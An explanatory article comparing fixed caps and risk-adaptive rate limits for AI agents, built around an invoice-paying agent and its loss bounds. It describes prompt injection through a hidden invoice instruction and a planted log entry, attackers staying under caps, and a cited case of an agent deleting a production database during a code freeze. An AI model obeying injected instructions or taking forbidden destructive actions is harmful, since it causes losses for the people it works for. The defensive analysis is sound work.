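# Fixed and Risk-Adaptive Rate Limits on Automated Actions

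## How a rate limit on automated actions works

A rate limit caps how many actions, or how much value, can go through in a set time. Websites limit password attempts, banks limit transfers, and cloud companies limit requests from customers' programs. Rate limits now also apply to AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that choose and carry out actions with little supervision. An agent can repeat a mistake, or repeatedly carry out a thief's instruction, much faster than a clerk could.

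Suppose a company uses an agent to read suppliers' invoices, match them to purchase orders and pay them. It normally makes 10 payments an hour, but at month end, when many invoices fall due together, it makes 60. A criminal hides text in an invoice that leads the agent to pay a stranger's account repeatedly. The agent has permission to make payments of this kind, so a check that looks at one payment at a time may pass them all. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), which presents a security system for agents, describes a similar attack in which a planted log entry induces an agent to restart a service over and over. Each restart is allowed, but together they keep the service down. A rate limit addresses this by restricting how many actions the agent can take in a given period. The difficulty is that 60 payments in an hour could be theft or normal month-end activity.

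Whoever sets the limit must decide what to count, whose activity to combine, what period to count over, and what happens when the count reaches the limit.

### What to count

The crudest unit to count is the call, meaning any request the agent sends to other software. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a defence against attacks that exhaust an agent's resources, allows 100 calls to the language model and 400 calls to tools in one run of a task. A plain count of tool calls counts looking up an invoice the same as paying it. GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API*, the code-hosting site's rules for programs that connect to it, counts most requests that only read as one point and most that write as five. A program with 900 points a minute can therefore make 900 such reads or 180 such writes. Du and colleagues separately count all tool calls, calls that change data or reach a third party, and the amount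 of text the model processes.

The other obvious unit for the payments agent is money, because a limit on the number of payments treats ten payments of $40 the same as ten of $400,000. A money limit can apply to each payment or to the running total. A designer usually needs both, because a limit of $200 per transfer with no limit on the total would allow a thousand transfers of $200. FedNow, the US central bank's instant-payment service, combines several units. According to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow® Service launches new risk mitigation features and $1 million transaction limit*, the service raised the maximum per transfer from $500,000 to $1 million and also let banks set their own thresholds for dollar value and velocity, the industry's word for how often payments go out.

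Unlike the amount of a payment, which is fixed before the money moves, the cost of a call to a language model only becomes clear afterwards. *Persistent Billable State* (2026), on attacks that run up an agent's bill, includes a spending breaker that stops all further calls once one exceeds the limit, but the company still pays for that call. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software layer that agents run on, handles this by reserving the largest amount an operation could use, then settling the account when the operation ends. If the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists, it charges the maximum. Under that rule, a payment that timed out would count in full, even though it may not have reached the supplier.

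### Whose activity to add together

If the company caps each session at 10 payments an hour, an agent that opens five sessions can make 50. *Agent libOS* prevents this by counting each use against the process that acts and every process above it, so a helper agent draws on its parent's budget instead of getting a new one. GitHub counts requests by user, so those made with a user's own access tokens and those made by apps the user has authorised share one limit of 5,000 an hour. It counts anonymous requests by internet address and allows 60 an hour from each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for developers, recommends a single limiter for all agents that share a key to a provider's service.

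When many agents share one limit, a busy agent can block the others. For example, if the payments agent shares an allowance with the agent that reimburses staff expenses, either one could use up the allowance on a busy morning and stop the other from acting. A company can combine individual and shared limits by setting one for each agent and a larger one for their owner.

### Over what time: windows and buckets

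The simplest way to time a rate limit is with a fixed window. The limiter counts an agent's actions from 9:00 to 10:00, then resets to zero and counts again, and it needs only one counter for each agent. The weakness is that an agent can act in quick succession on both sides of a reset. Under a cap of 10 payments an hour, it can make 10 at 9:59 and 10 more at 10:01. Those 20 payments in two minutes are twice the hourly cap, but neither hour's count exceeds it. Cloudflare's *Rate limiting*, a guide to the company's gateway for AI traffic, gives the same example with a cap of ten requests per ten minutes, where ten requests at 12:09 and ten at 12:11 all succeed.

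A sliding window allows no more than 10 payments in the last 60 minutes, so it blocks the batch at 10:01. An exact version has to store the time of every recent payment, so many systems use an estimate instead. They multiply the previous hour's count by the share of that hour that still falls within the last 60 minutes, then add the current hour's count. Upstash, which offers such a limiter, points out that the estimate assumes an even flow through the previous window, but an attacker's payments may be bunched together. If the agent made 10 payments at 9:59, the estimate at 10:30 counts them as five, and the limiter allows five more, for a true total of 15 in the past hour. If the second batch waits until 10:58, the total can reach 19. This is nearly double the limit, as with the fixed window, but spread over about an hour instead of two minutes.

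A token bucket limits payments without using windows. The bucket holds at most b permits, called tokens (unrelated to the tokens of text that language models read). New tokens are added at a steady rate r, and any that arrive when the bucket is full are discarded. Each payment uses one token, and if none are left, the payment is over the limit. An agent that has been inactive can therefore make a burst of up to b payments, after which it has to keep to the rate r. The limiter needs to store only two values per agent, the number of tokens left and the time of the last update.

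The bucket comes with a guarantee. In any period of length t, the agent can spend the tokens already in the bucket, which number at most b, and those that drip in, which number at most rt. So:

actions in time t ≤ b + rt

The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* proves the same bound by showing that tokens left plus actions taken, minus rt, stays constant as long as the bucket doesn't overflow. *Specification of the Controlled-Load Network Element Service* (Wroclawski, 1997), an internet standard for network traffic, requires the bound to hold "over all time periods", so a burst can't exceed it by straddling the boundary between two periods.

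If the payments agent's bucket holds b = 20 tokens and refills at r = 10 tokens an hour, the agent can make at most 20 + 10 × 8 = 100 payments in an eight-hour day (t = 8), whoever is directing it. Multiplying that count by the largest payment allowed gives the most money that could be lost. A normal day of 80 payments fits within the limit, with 20 to spare for a morning backlog.

This limit is too low for month end. At 60 payments an hour, the agent uses 50 more tokens an hour than the bucket gains, so a full bucket is empty after 24 minutes. After that, the agent can make one payment every six minutes, and by evening it has made only 100 of the 480 payments due. The company could enlarge the bucket to 400 tokens, but then a hijacked agent could make 400 payments at once on any quiet day. Raising the refill rate to 60 tokens an hour instead would let a hijacked agent make 500 payments in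 a day.

Running two limits together is part of the answer. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* describes the usual pair, a small bucket that controls the peak rate and a larger one that controls the average. If the company adds a second bucket that holds two tokens and gains one a minute, the spare 20 payments take about 18 minutes to go out, and someone might notice. GitHub similarly limits requests that create content to 80 a minute and 500 an hour, so a program at full speed uses up the hour's allowance in a little over six minutes. *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (Polli, Martinez and Miller, 2026), a draft standard for how servers announce their limits, recommends backing a long window with a short one, because a client may otherwise use most of the long window's quota in a small part of it.

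### What happens at the limit

The simplest response to an action over the limit is to refuse it. Cloudflare returns the web's standard error for too many requests and does not process the call. FedNow rejects transfers that exceed a threshold the institution has defined, according to Corporate One's *June 2025 FedNow Service enhancements* (2025), a notice to financial institutions. Network engineers call refusal "policing" and the main alternative, delay, "shaping." A delayed payment waits in a queue until the bucket refills. Delay is better for a supplier at month end and gives staff some time to find a fraudulent payment before it leaves, but if nobody checks the queue, the fraudulent payment still goes out.

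A step-up falls between these and demands extra proof or approval before the action proceeds. For the payments agent, this would most likely mean handing the batch to a person in the finance department. Du and colleagues suggest user confirmation as an option, but their own system mostly runs without human involvement. It blocks a call that breaks a limit stated in the user's request. When a run only exceeds the usual level of activity for its kind of task, the system holds the call, prompts the agent to reconsider, and raises the threshold to 1.5 times its old value. A threshold of 20 calls becomes 30, then 45, then 67, so this kind of limit interrupts a runaway agent several times but never stops it permanently.

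A rate limit can also respond in stages. *SPOQ* (2026), a system for running teams of coding agents, recommends a warning at 80% of the allowance, throttling at 90% and a halt at 100%. These percentages need to suit the agent's normal workload. With an allowance of 100 payments a day, the accounts-payable agent would trigger the warning on its 80th payment every ordinary afternoon, and staff would soon learn to ignore it.

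Rate limiters differ in whether a refused attempt counts toward the limit. In the textbook token bucket it doesn't, because the limiter removes a token only when an action goes through. Polli and colleagues let the server decide. The choice matters with agents because they retry. *SPOQ* reports one runaway agent that used up about $15 of model time before anyone detected it. A limit on completed payments would not prevent that kind of waste, so a separate limit on attempts is needed.

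### Fixed caps, risk-adaptive limits and ceilings

A fixed cap is a rate limit that does not depend on how the limited party behaves. It can vary by party or date. If the company allows 10 payments an hour in ordinary weeks and 60 in the last two days of the month, the cap is still fixed, because the agent's behavior doesn't affect it. FedNow's thresholds are also fixed in this sense, though they may differ between an established business and a new account holder.

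A risk-adaptive limit tightens when a measure of risk rises, and may loosen when it falls. The measure is often a risk score, a numerical estimate of how likely an action or session is to be harmful. When the score rises, the limiter can shrink the bucket or slow the drip. Most such measures need a baseline, a record of normal behaviour to compare against. For the payments agent, the warning sign might be a run of payees it has never paid before. A ceiling is a fixed cap on how far a risk-adaptive limit can loosen.

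*Persistent Billable State* describes an agent system with both kinds of limit. The system's middle setting caps a session at 50,000 tokens of text sent to the model, regardless of how the session behaves. A monitor adds a minimal, all-or-nothing form of risk adaptation. It compares each turn's input with the previous turn's and trips if the jump exceeds a set size, or if the jump is large both in absolute terms and relative to the first turn.

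Engineers also use "adaptive" or "dynamic" for limits that follow the load on a server rather than risk. Polli and colleagues distinguish the two with separate error types, one for "temporary reduced capacity" and one for "abnormal usage detected". In one of their examples, a server short of resources cuts a client's remaining requests for the minute from about 60 to 20, although the client has done nothing unusual. A load-based limit would be tightest for the payments agent at month end, when other companies are also paying their bills, and loosest in the middle of the night, when the servers are idle and nobody is in the finance office.

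Any limit can fail by letting harm through or by stopping legitimate work. *DreamGuard* (2026), a monitor that passes, holds or blocks each step an agent proposes, aims to intervene before unsafe actions while keeping false alerts on safe runs to a minimum. Recall is the share of harmful cases that a check catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of legitimate cases that it flags or slows. Suppose the payments agent makes 1,000 legitimate payments and 10 fraudulent ones, and a check flags 50 of the legitimate payments and 8 of the fraudulent ones. Its recall is 80% and its false alarm rate is 5%, but 50 of the 58 flagged payments that someone in finance has to review are legitimate.

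Designers sometimes choose the false alarm rate first and derive the limit from it. Du and colleagues set each of their activity thresholds at the 95th percentile of past harmless runs, so about one harmless run in twenty exceeds each threshold, provided new tasks resemble the old ones. With three thresholds, the share of harmless runs that exceed at least one is between 5% and 15%, depending on how much they overlap. The percentile does not measure recall, which depends on how much activity an attack needs, and a theft made in one large payment needs very little.

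## The case for fixed caps

The best argument for a fixed cap is that it limits the damage even if nobody recognises the attack. A risk-adaptive limit tightens only when something looks wrong, so an agent that steals while appearing normal keeps its full allowance. A fixed cap applies equally to a hijacked agent, a faulty one and one doing its job. Before switching the agent on, the company can therefore work out the most it could lose per hour.

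### The loss bound

Let c be the cap in actions per hour, T the number of hours until someone notices and stops the agent, and L the most that one action can lose. The agent can take at most c × T actions before it stops, so:

loss ≤ c × T × L

Suppose the company from the earlier example caps its payments agent at 60 payments an hour, enough for the month-end workload, and limits each payment to $50. A criminal takes over the agent at 9:00 and nobody notices until 17:00. The company can lose at most 60 × 8 × $50 = $24,000, whatever the agent's intentions and however well it disguises its behavior.

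The figure is exact for a sliding window. If the count resets on the hour, an eight-hour theft can span nine windows, which raises the worst case to $27,000. A token bucket that holds 60 tokens and gains 60 an hour has the same $27,000 worst case.

The formula helps only if the company controls all three factors. L is $50 here because the company capped individual payments, but L has no natural maximum for some actions. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on setting spending limits for agents before they run, cites a July 2025 incident in which an agent deleted a production database during a code freeze it had acknowledged. A cap of one deletion an hour would have allowed the deletion.

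T is the weakest of the three factors, because a thief can lengthen it by hiding the fraud well. The cap limits the loss per hour, but the total grows until someone discovers the fraud. If that doesn't happen until the monthly reconciliation, after 21 working days, the same cap allows a loss of $504,000. To limit the total loss even when fraud goes undetected, the company also needs a cap on the total that stays in force until a person acts.

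Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls*, a guide to the company's wallets for agents that pay for web services, recommends keeping only a small working budget in the agent's wallet. If the payments agent starts each day with $4,000, enough for an ordinary day's 80 payments, a thief can take at most $4,000 before the next refill. With an automatic refill every morning, the total loss would again depend on T, though it would grow at a much lower daily rate.

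*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the probability of harm. Giving an agent more actions never lowers the chance that it does harm at some point in the run, so a company that will tolerate only a certain risk has a largest acceptable budget. In the simplest version, each action has a probability e of causing the harm and a probability h of ending the run for any reason, harm included. The chance of harm within K actions is then:

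(e/h) × (1 − (1 − h)^K)

With e at 0.1% and h at 1%, a company that accepts a 5% chance of harm can allow 68 actions. Unlike the dollar bound, which uses no probabilities, this number depends on good estimates of e and h, and on both staying constant as the budget changes.

### Other advantages of a fixed value

A fixed cap needs no baseline, so it works on an agent's first day. Circle, which issues the dollar-backed digital token USDC, limits an agent's wallet to 100 USDC a month if the owner hasn't set a transfer limit. A risk-adaptive limit would have no history for a new agent, so its baseline would have to be based on other agents or on a guess.

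An agent also can't raise a fixed cap through its own behavior. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the AI company's rules for programs that use its models, includes a "ramp limit" that a customer can raise this way. The ramp limit equals the customer's highest recent usage per minute plus a set step, so a customer who increases usage by one step a minute keeps raising it. If the payments agent had a similar limit, with a step of five payments an hour, a hijacked agent could go from 10 payments an hour to 60 in ten hours. Anthropic's ramp limit can't rise above the customer's ordinary rate limit.

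This advantage disappears if the agent can edit the cap. Coinbase lets only the wallet's owner set spending limits, and Fireblocks recommends requiring two approvers for any change. Circle emails a one-time code to confirm a change, which is weaker protection if the agent can read that mailbox.

Testing a fixed cap is simple in principle. If the cap is 60 payments an hour, a tester can send 61 within an hour and check that the last one fails. Testing a risk score takes a collection of realistic attacks, and the next attack may not resemble them. A fixed cap can still fail unnoticed. *Bounded Loops* reports an enforcement defect in its own software, found after the software's bounds had been proved. Everything an operator could inspect looked correct. The paper recommends asking which test would fail if someone deleted the enforcement code, because an operator can't learn that by reading the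 settings.

Finally, a capped system can safely refuse actions when data are missing. If the counter is unavailable, the payments agent can stop, though some payments will be late. Not every design does this, and the loss bound doesn't cover money that the counter misses. Under MetaMask's *Outflow policy*, for another agent wallet, some signed authorisations don't count towards the 24-hour total, and users are expected to rely on lists of approved addresses when an outflow can't be tracked reliably.

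### Limits that stop requests and alerts that don't

Fixed caps are already common, from login lockouts to the limit on contactless card payments. In *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, Ansari (2026) found rate limits in production at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Ansari rated the limits relevant to six of 12 combinations of attacker role and skill, with adequate coverage of two and partial coverage of four.

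Anthropic limits requests and tokens of text per minute, and caps monthly spending at $500, $1,000 or $200,000, depending on the customer's tier. When a customer reaches the cap, service pauses until the next month unless they obtain a higher limit. Customers with custom arrangements have no monthly cap. Customers move to higher tiers based on their usage history, so these limits are fixed from day to day but change with customers' behaviour over months.

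OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes a hard limit, which makes requests fail once spending reaches a set amount, and an alert, which sends a message and lets traffic continue. Customers can easily confuse the two, partly because OpenAI's settings have changed. Willison (2024) quoted a notice that OpenAI would reject requests above a project's monthly cap, and welcomed it as protection against bankruptcy if a public demo went viral. A later notice, quoted in the forum thread *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, described the monthly budget as a soft threshold that didn't interrupt requests. OpenAI now has a separate switch for enforcing the limit.

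An alert can only shorten T in the loss formula. If it gets someone to stop the payments agent within an hour, the worst-case loss falls from $24,000 to $3,000. If it arrives at 18:00 on Friday and nobody reads it until 9:00 on Monday, the agent can run for 63 hours and lose $189,000.

Hard limits can also take effect late. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* reports a delay of about ten minutes for its project caps, and users pay for any excess. Google's *Billing* warns that long tasks, including agent sessions, may also overrun a project's cap. The maximum is therefore the spending cap plus whatever the agent can spend during the delay. For the payments agent, ten minutes at 60 payments an hour adds $500. Without an hourly limit, the overrun could be much larger, so a cap on total spending works best alongside a rate limit.

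The effect of a cap also depends on what happens after it trips. Mistral's *Usage limits* describes a cap that rejects requests until the next billing period or until the customer raises it. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, if an administrator lifts a tripped cap, it won't trip again that month unless the administrator also increases the amount. Someone who lifts the cap to restart a stalled service without increasing the amount could leave the service uncapped for weeks.

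### Spending limits in agent wallets

Wallet providers often combine caps over several periods, and the longer caps reduce losses when a theft goes undetected. An example from Circle allows 100 USDC per transaction, 500 a day, 2,000 a week and 5,000 a month. A theft caught on the first day costs at most 500 USDC. An undetected theft costs at most 5,000 a month, whereas the daily cap alone would allow 15,000 over 30 days.

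Where a cap is enforced matters as much as its amount. Fireblocks must sign each of the agent's payments, and it applies the limits before signing rather than in the agent's code, so they hold even if an attacker controls the computer the agent runs on. Circle's limits cover only requests that go through Circle, so another party that the owner has already authorised to draw on the wallet can exceed them.

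When a transaction would take the rolling 24-hour total over the limit, MetaMask requires the owner to approve it with a second form of authentication instead of refusing it. This is less disruptive to legitimate bursts of activity, but above the limit, only the owner's judgement restricts the total, so an owner who approves every prompt has no cap.

### The trading throttle

EU law applies a strict fixed cap to automated trading. Article 15 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms to control how many times an algorithmic strategy runs. After a number of repeated executions that the firm sets in advance, the trading system must be "automatically disabled until re-enabled by a designated staff member". Because the wording refers to the trading system, the shutdown may affect more than the strategy that reached the limit.

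The article gives no number or time period, so the throttle is a count that a person must reset. This removes T from the loss bound. If a firm allows 200 executions and each can lose at most $50, it can lose at most $10,000 before someone has to step in, whether the executions take a second or a week. Other controls in the article help limit the loss per execution, including maximum order values and price collars, which block orders outside a set price range. The protection depends on the check before the restart, since a staff member who re-enables the system without looking allows another 200 executions.

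ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, issued a briefing in February on how national authorities should supervise these controls. According to the text hosted by the Dutch regulator AFM, traders must not be able to override the throttle themselves, or get round a block by splitting the order into smaller ones. Firms must test their controls before deployment, after major changes and after any event that suggests a failure. A firm may omit the throttle if its strategies don't involve preset repeated execution, or if other controls achieve the same goal, but it must justify this in its annual self-assessment. ESMA also considers it good practice, where feasible, to update controls during the trading day as markets move, so it doesn't regard a permanently fixed value as ideal.

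### The problem of peak demand

The main objection to a fixed cap is that it must be high enough for the busiest legitimate hour, so it is much higher than needed in all the others. With the payments agent's cap set at 60 for month end, an attacker could add 50 payments an hour to the usual 10 on an ordinary day, worth $20,000 over eight hours, without delaying any supplier payments. An attacker who knows the cap can stay just below it. Lowering the cap to 10 would reduce the worst case to $4,000 but bring back the month-end backlog.

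A simulation in *Insuring Every Action* (2026) shows that a loose cap may achieve little. With an unrestricted agent handling refunds, the mean loss was $302. A static cap reduced it by 5%, to $287, and left the agent with 0.747 of its authority on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's own method, which gives the agent a risk budget and admits safer types of action first, reduced the loss to $147 and left the agent with slightly more authority, 0.77. These figures come from one simulated setting with a loss model that the researchers chose, so the size of the gap may differ in other settings. The result also partly supports better fixed caps, because a company can set separate caps by type of action without tracking the agent's behaviour.

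*Trident* (2026), a security design for agents that uses three language models, had the same problem with a different unit. It limits the information in a run, measured in bits of "influence" and "feedback". Setting the caps at the 95th percentile of attack-free runs allowed 39 to 88 bits of influence, depending on the model, while the median run in the main attack test used 19 to 26. The caps never took effect in the tests, and the protection came from other parts of the design. The researchers estimated the effect of a 32-bit cap by replaying the runs. With GPT-4.1, attack success without user review fell from 4.1% to 3.1%, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 54.2% to 49.0%. With the other models, the tighter cap reduced task completion by 8 to 15 percentage points. These losses may be overstated, since an agent that could see its remaining budget might have planned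 around it.

### How far separate caps close the gap

Defenders of fixed caps can reply that a company doesn't have to use one number for everything. It could schedule the cap to rise from 10 payments an hour to 60 at month end, as in the earlier example. It could also set a cap of two an hour for payments to new or recently changed bank accounts, if legitimate payments of that kind never exceed that rate. The table shows the most a thief could take in eight hours at $50 a payment.

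| Caps in force | Ordinary day | Month-end day |
|---|---:|---:|
| 60 an hour all month | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| 10 an hour, rising to 60 at month end | $4,000 | $24,000 |
| Same, plus 2 an hour to new accounts: theft to a new account | $800 | $800 |
| Same, plus 2 an hour to new accounts: theft through an existing supplier | $4,000 | $24,000 |

The calendar removes five-sixths of the exposure on ordinary days but none at month end, so a thief who can choose when to send a poisoned invoice will send it then. The cap on new accounts does better because a thief usually needs to add one, but it doesn't help against a dishonest supplier already on file.

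Time of day is an easier case. If the agent has no legitimate work at night, the company can set the night-time cap to zero. A theft that began at 18:00 and went unnoticed until 9:00 could cost $45,000 under a constant cap of 60 an hour, but would cost nothing until morning with the night-time cap.

Caps set for each task can follow demand more closely than caps set by the calendar. Cobo's *Spend limits* describes wallet limits that the user sets for each task and can't change once the task begins. The company could count the approved invoices before each batch and allow exactly that many payments. Any fraudulent payment would then leave a supplier unpaid, and the supplier's complaint might shorten T. The count has to come from a source the attacker can't change, because each fake invoice on the approved list would raise the cap by one payment.

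Each extra cap also needs its own headroom. Suppose the payments agent peaks at 60 payments an hour at month end and makes 10 an hour in mid-month, while the expenses agent makes 10 an hour at month end and peaks at 40 in mid-month. Separate caps that allow for each peak add up to 100 an hour, although the two agents together never need more than 70. The company can fix this by adding a shared cap of 70 across both agents. Anthropic similarly applies a customer's overall limit even if the limits on its workspaces add up to more.

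Separate caps work best when the company can predict demand from the date, the hour or the task. In an unexpected rush, such as a backlog after a system failure, someone has to raise the cap by hand. The EU trading rules offer a cautious model for this. A firm can submit a blocked order only as a temporary exception for a specific trade, after risk management has checked it and a designated person has approved it. That process is workable for a few large orders, but for 400 payments of $50 it would take up much of the time that the agent was meant to save.

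## The case for limits that tighten with risk

Supporters of risk-adaptive limits want to avoid choosing one fixed limit for the busiest hour. The payments agent could keep a limit of 60 payments an hour all month, and the limiter would reduce it only when the agent's behaviour looked wrong. Nobody would have to predict a backlog or approve 400 small payments by hand. But the company would depend on a program to distinguish theft from a busy day.

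### From secret documents to software agents

The idea comes from access control, the part of computer security that governs who may read or change what. In 2004 JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, reviewed the system for protecting classified information. It found the rules so rigid that people worked around them, for example by underclassifying documents to make them easier to carry between meetings. The Washington Times (2004) quoted the panel's complaint that the system had no "knob" for trading security against operational needs.

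JASON proposed deciding how much risk the country could bear and then allowing access until risk reached "its tolerable maximum (but no higher)", according to Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004). The panel suggested measuring risk in tokens. One token would represent the risk of letting an average person with a Secret clearance view one document on a screen for one day. A paper copy would require more tokens because JASON considered it riskier.

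Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, developed a mathematical version and applied it to an experimental IBM system for analysing data. They defined risk as expected damage:

risk = probability of damage × value of damage

Suppose a report would cost a firm $1 million if it leaked, and a particular reader has a 2% chance of leaking it. The risk is $20,000. The system refuses access if the risk is above a "hard boundary" and allows it if the risk is below a "soft boundary". Between the two, it allows access but takes precautions, such as closer auditing, and can charge the reader's risk budget, which works like a line of credit. With a soft boundary of $5,000, each such report would use $15,000 of the budget, so a budget of $60,000 would cover four.

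The firm can move both boundaries as conditions change. In the paper's example, a brokerage shares its secrets more widely when markets are behaving unusually and restricts access when times are good. Both JASON and Cheng's team mainly wanted to give people access to more information, and they capped the total risk to make that acceptable.

Cheng and colleagues concluded that an organisation's total risk would stay below the sum of its users' credit lines. However, accesses below the soft boundary do not use any credit, so their risk is not counted. This hardly matters for a person, who can read only so many low-risk documents in a day, but a program can open thousands.

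The idea did not spread far. Du and colleagues suggest this was because ordinary permissions worked well enough for people. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) also reviews practical doubts. The designers of one later scheme worried that budgeting would burden users, and that users would spend whatever they had left just before each period ended. They also found it hard to decide how much of the budget each task should use.

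### Why agents revived the idea

Permissions often give employees more power than they need. According to Du and colleagues, this is tolerable because most people act in good faith, fear the consequences of misconduct and can do only so much in an hour. Audits don't deter an AI agent, and a hidden instruction can make it act against its owner's interests.

Agents are also fast. Authensor's *Designing a Rate Limiter for AI Agent Safety* (2026), a blog post by the makers of a safety tool for agents, describes an agent that tried to install one software package 47 times in under three seconds. Each attempt failed because of a network error that the agent couldn't detect. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, 2025) argues that machine speed magnifies the consequences of a single wrong access decision, because the agent can carry out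 a complex plan before anyone reacts.

The other main reason is that individually permitted actions can add up to harm. Mohammadi's *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents, each with a rate limit and a $50,000 maximum per order. Their company could tolerate $250,000 of exposure, meaning money it would not recover if the purchases went wrong. When a price alert led all the agents to buy at once, every order passed its own check, but the combined exposure averaged 2.4 times what the company could tolerate. With 1,000 agents, it was 48 times.

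A fixed cap shared by all 50 agents would also stop the buying, which weakens accumulation as an argument for adaptive limits. The argument is stronger when evidence of an attack also accumulates. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Safety Does Not Compose* that a defence that works on 95% of tasks will more likely than not fail at least once in 14 tasks, if its failures are independent. An adaptive limit can tighten on the 14th task in response to suspicious events in the first 13, whereas a fixed cap stays the same.

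### From signal to limit

A risk-adaptive limiter starts with signals it can observe about the agent. *ClawSentry* (2026), a security monitor for agents, tracks how often an agent uses its tools. Ten calls to one tool in five seconds set one part of its risk score to 2. Twenty calls to one tool in a minute, or 60 calls in all, set that part to at least 1. The monitor also counts recent high-risk events and uses whichever signal is higher.

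These defaults wouldn't help with the payments agent, which makes at most one payment a minute. Better signals for it would be new payees, recently changed bank details or several payments for the same invoice. The operator can change *ClawSentry*'s thresholds, but someone has to know what normal activity looks like.

The baseline supplies that knowledge. Du and colleagues sort past requests into categories, such as scheduling meetings, and set separate thresholds for each. A request that fits no category gets access to every tool and the highest thresholds of any category. Du and colleagues assume the user's request is honest, in which case an attacker can't exploit this directly. But the system still gives the most freedom to unfamiliar tasks, about which it has the least information.

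The payments agent needs a baseline that includes several month ends. If the limiter compared each day with the average day, it would raise an alarm at every month end, when the agent goes from 10 payments an hour to 60. A baseline that updates itself can also drift if the agent's behaviour changes slowly.

The limiter then combines the signals into a risk score. Cheng and colleagues rank accesses by how likely misuse seems, then assign higher probabilities to higher ranks. They acknowledge that these probabilities are guesses, but argue that every decision about access rests on a guess. A score of 0.8 from such a system means more risk than 0.4, but not necessarily twice as much.

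Fleming and colleagues score the potential for damage instead of unusual behaviour. Each tool has a risk score, and a language model works out which tools a task needs. In their examples, a task's score is the highest among its tools. The model also estimates the uncertainty in its plan. If either the risk score or the uncertainty is above its threshold, the request goes to a security officer. For example, a request to isolate a hacked database scores 9.5 out of 10 because it involves changing a firewall. The risk threshold is 8, so the request goes to the officer. A request to post a count of new sales leads scores 3 and goes through automatically.

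A score of this kind depends on which tools the agent uses, but not on how often it uses them, so the payments agent would get the same score for its first payment of the day and its 480th. To catch a runaway agent, the company would need to add a signal that increases as the agent repeats an action.

Next, a function converts the score into a limit:

L(t) = L₀ × g(score)

Here L(t) is the limit at time t, L₀ is the normal limit, and g is the fraction of the normal limit that the agent keeps. Suppose g is 1 when the score is low, 0.5 when it is in the middle band and 1/12 when it is high. If the payments agent's normal limit is 60 payments an hour, its limits in the three bands are 60, 30 and 5.

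Authensor's limiter works similarly. It halves the limits when the score passes a warning threshold. At a critical threshold, it allows one action a minute in each category, such as file operations or network requests. Authensor describes this as effectively forcing human approval of every action. But the limiter queues excess actions until the allowance refills, so they still go out one at a time if nobody is watching. The critical limit is a large cut for file operations, which default to 30 a minute, but it still allows the payments agent 60 actions an hour, which is its full month-end workload.

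Parkinson and colleagues propose changing the price of an agent's permissions instead of its limit. The price rises as a session has more of three dangerous properties: exposure to untrusted content, access to sensitive data, and the ability to send data out or change things. One property multiplies the price by 1.5 and two multiply it by 3. The system refuses any request that would combine all three. An agent with a fixed budget could therefore hold the same extra permissions for half as long with two properties as with one.

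Finally, the limiter needs a rule for loosening. The simplest is to lower the score over time, but an attacker can wait for it to fall, so Wu and colleagues stop lowering it once the system records a clear rule violation. Du and colleagues loosen their thresholds after each interruption. Other designers leave the decision to a person, which is safer against a patient attacker, but a false alarm on Friday evening could slow the agent all weekend.

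### Adaptive limits in use

Microsoft offers risk-adaptive controls for agents with accounts in Entra, its system for managing identities. Entra ID Protection compares each agent's activity with its normal pattern and flags anomalies, such as a jump in sign-ins, use of an unfamiliar resource or a failed attempt to access something without permission. It also flags an agent that signs in on behalf of a person whose own account looks risky. Customers can use a Microsoft template to block agents that the system rates as high risk. In the formula above, g would then be 1 for most agents and 0 for blocked ones.

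Microsoft lists all of these detections as offline, meaning they don't run in real time, so a hijacked agent could finish a short theft before the system flags it. Microsoft also warns that without a blocking policy, a compromised agent can keep its access indefinitely, even after the system has flagged it. With a policy in place, Entra checks the agent's risk each time it requests a new access credential.

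An administrator can clear a flag in two ways. "Dismiss risk" clears it but leaves the system watching for similar activity. "Confirm safe" also tells the system to avoid flagging such activity again. An administrator who mistakes an attack for a false alarm and chooses "Confirm safe" could make the next attack harder to detect.

OpenAI's controls depend on both the model and the customer's behaviour. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes automated monitoring of models the company rates High or Critical for cybersecurity, including GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. If suspicious activity reaches certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily limit access while it reviews the activity.

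According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, an earlier design used classifiers to send high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to the less capable GPT-5.2, so customers could keep working. In the previous section's loss formula, this reduces L, the harm one action can do, without changing the number of actions. A similar limit for the payments agent would cut the maximum payment from $50 to $5 when the score rises. Small expenses would still go out on time, and a thief would get a tenth as much from each payment.

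### The runaway payments agent

Suppose the payments agent malfunctions and makes 60 payments an hour for eight hours. A fixed cap of 60 an hour allows all 480. An adaptive limit that starts at 60 and drops to 5 when the malfunction is detected after an hour allows 60 payments in the first hour and 35 over the next seven, or 95 in total. At $50 a payment, the most the company can lose falls from $24,000 to $4,750.

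Much depends on how fast the limiter reacts. If it takes D hours, the number of payments is:

60D + 5(8 − D)

Each hour of delay adds 55 payments, or $2,750. If the limiter takes four hours to respond, 260 payments go out. If its analysis runs overnight, all 480 go out and the adaptive limit prevents none of them.

The comparison also depends on the choice of fixed cap. The calendar cap from the previous section, which allows 10 payments an hour on ordinary days, would pass only 80 payments, fewer than the adaptive limit, and it needs no scorer. The adaptive limit does better when the company can't predict demand, for example after a system failure leaves hundreds of invoices waiting. The calendar cap would delay those payments, while an adaptive limit with a good scorer would let them through because they go to known suppliers.

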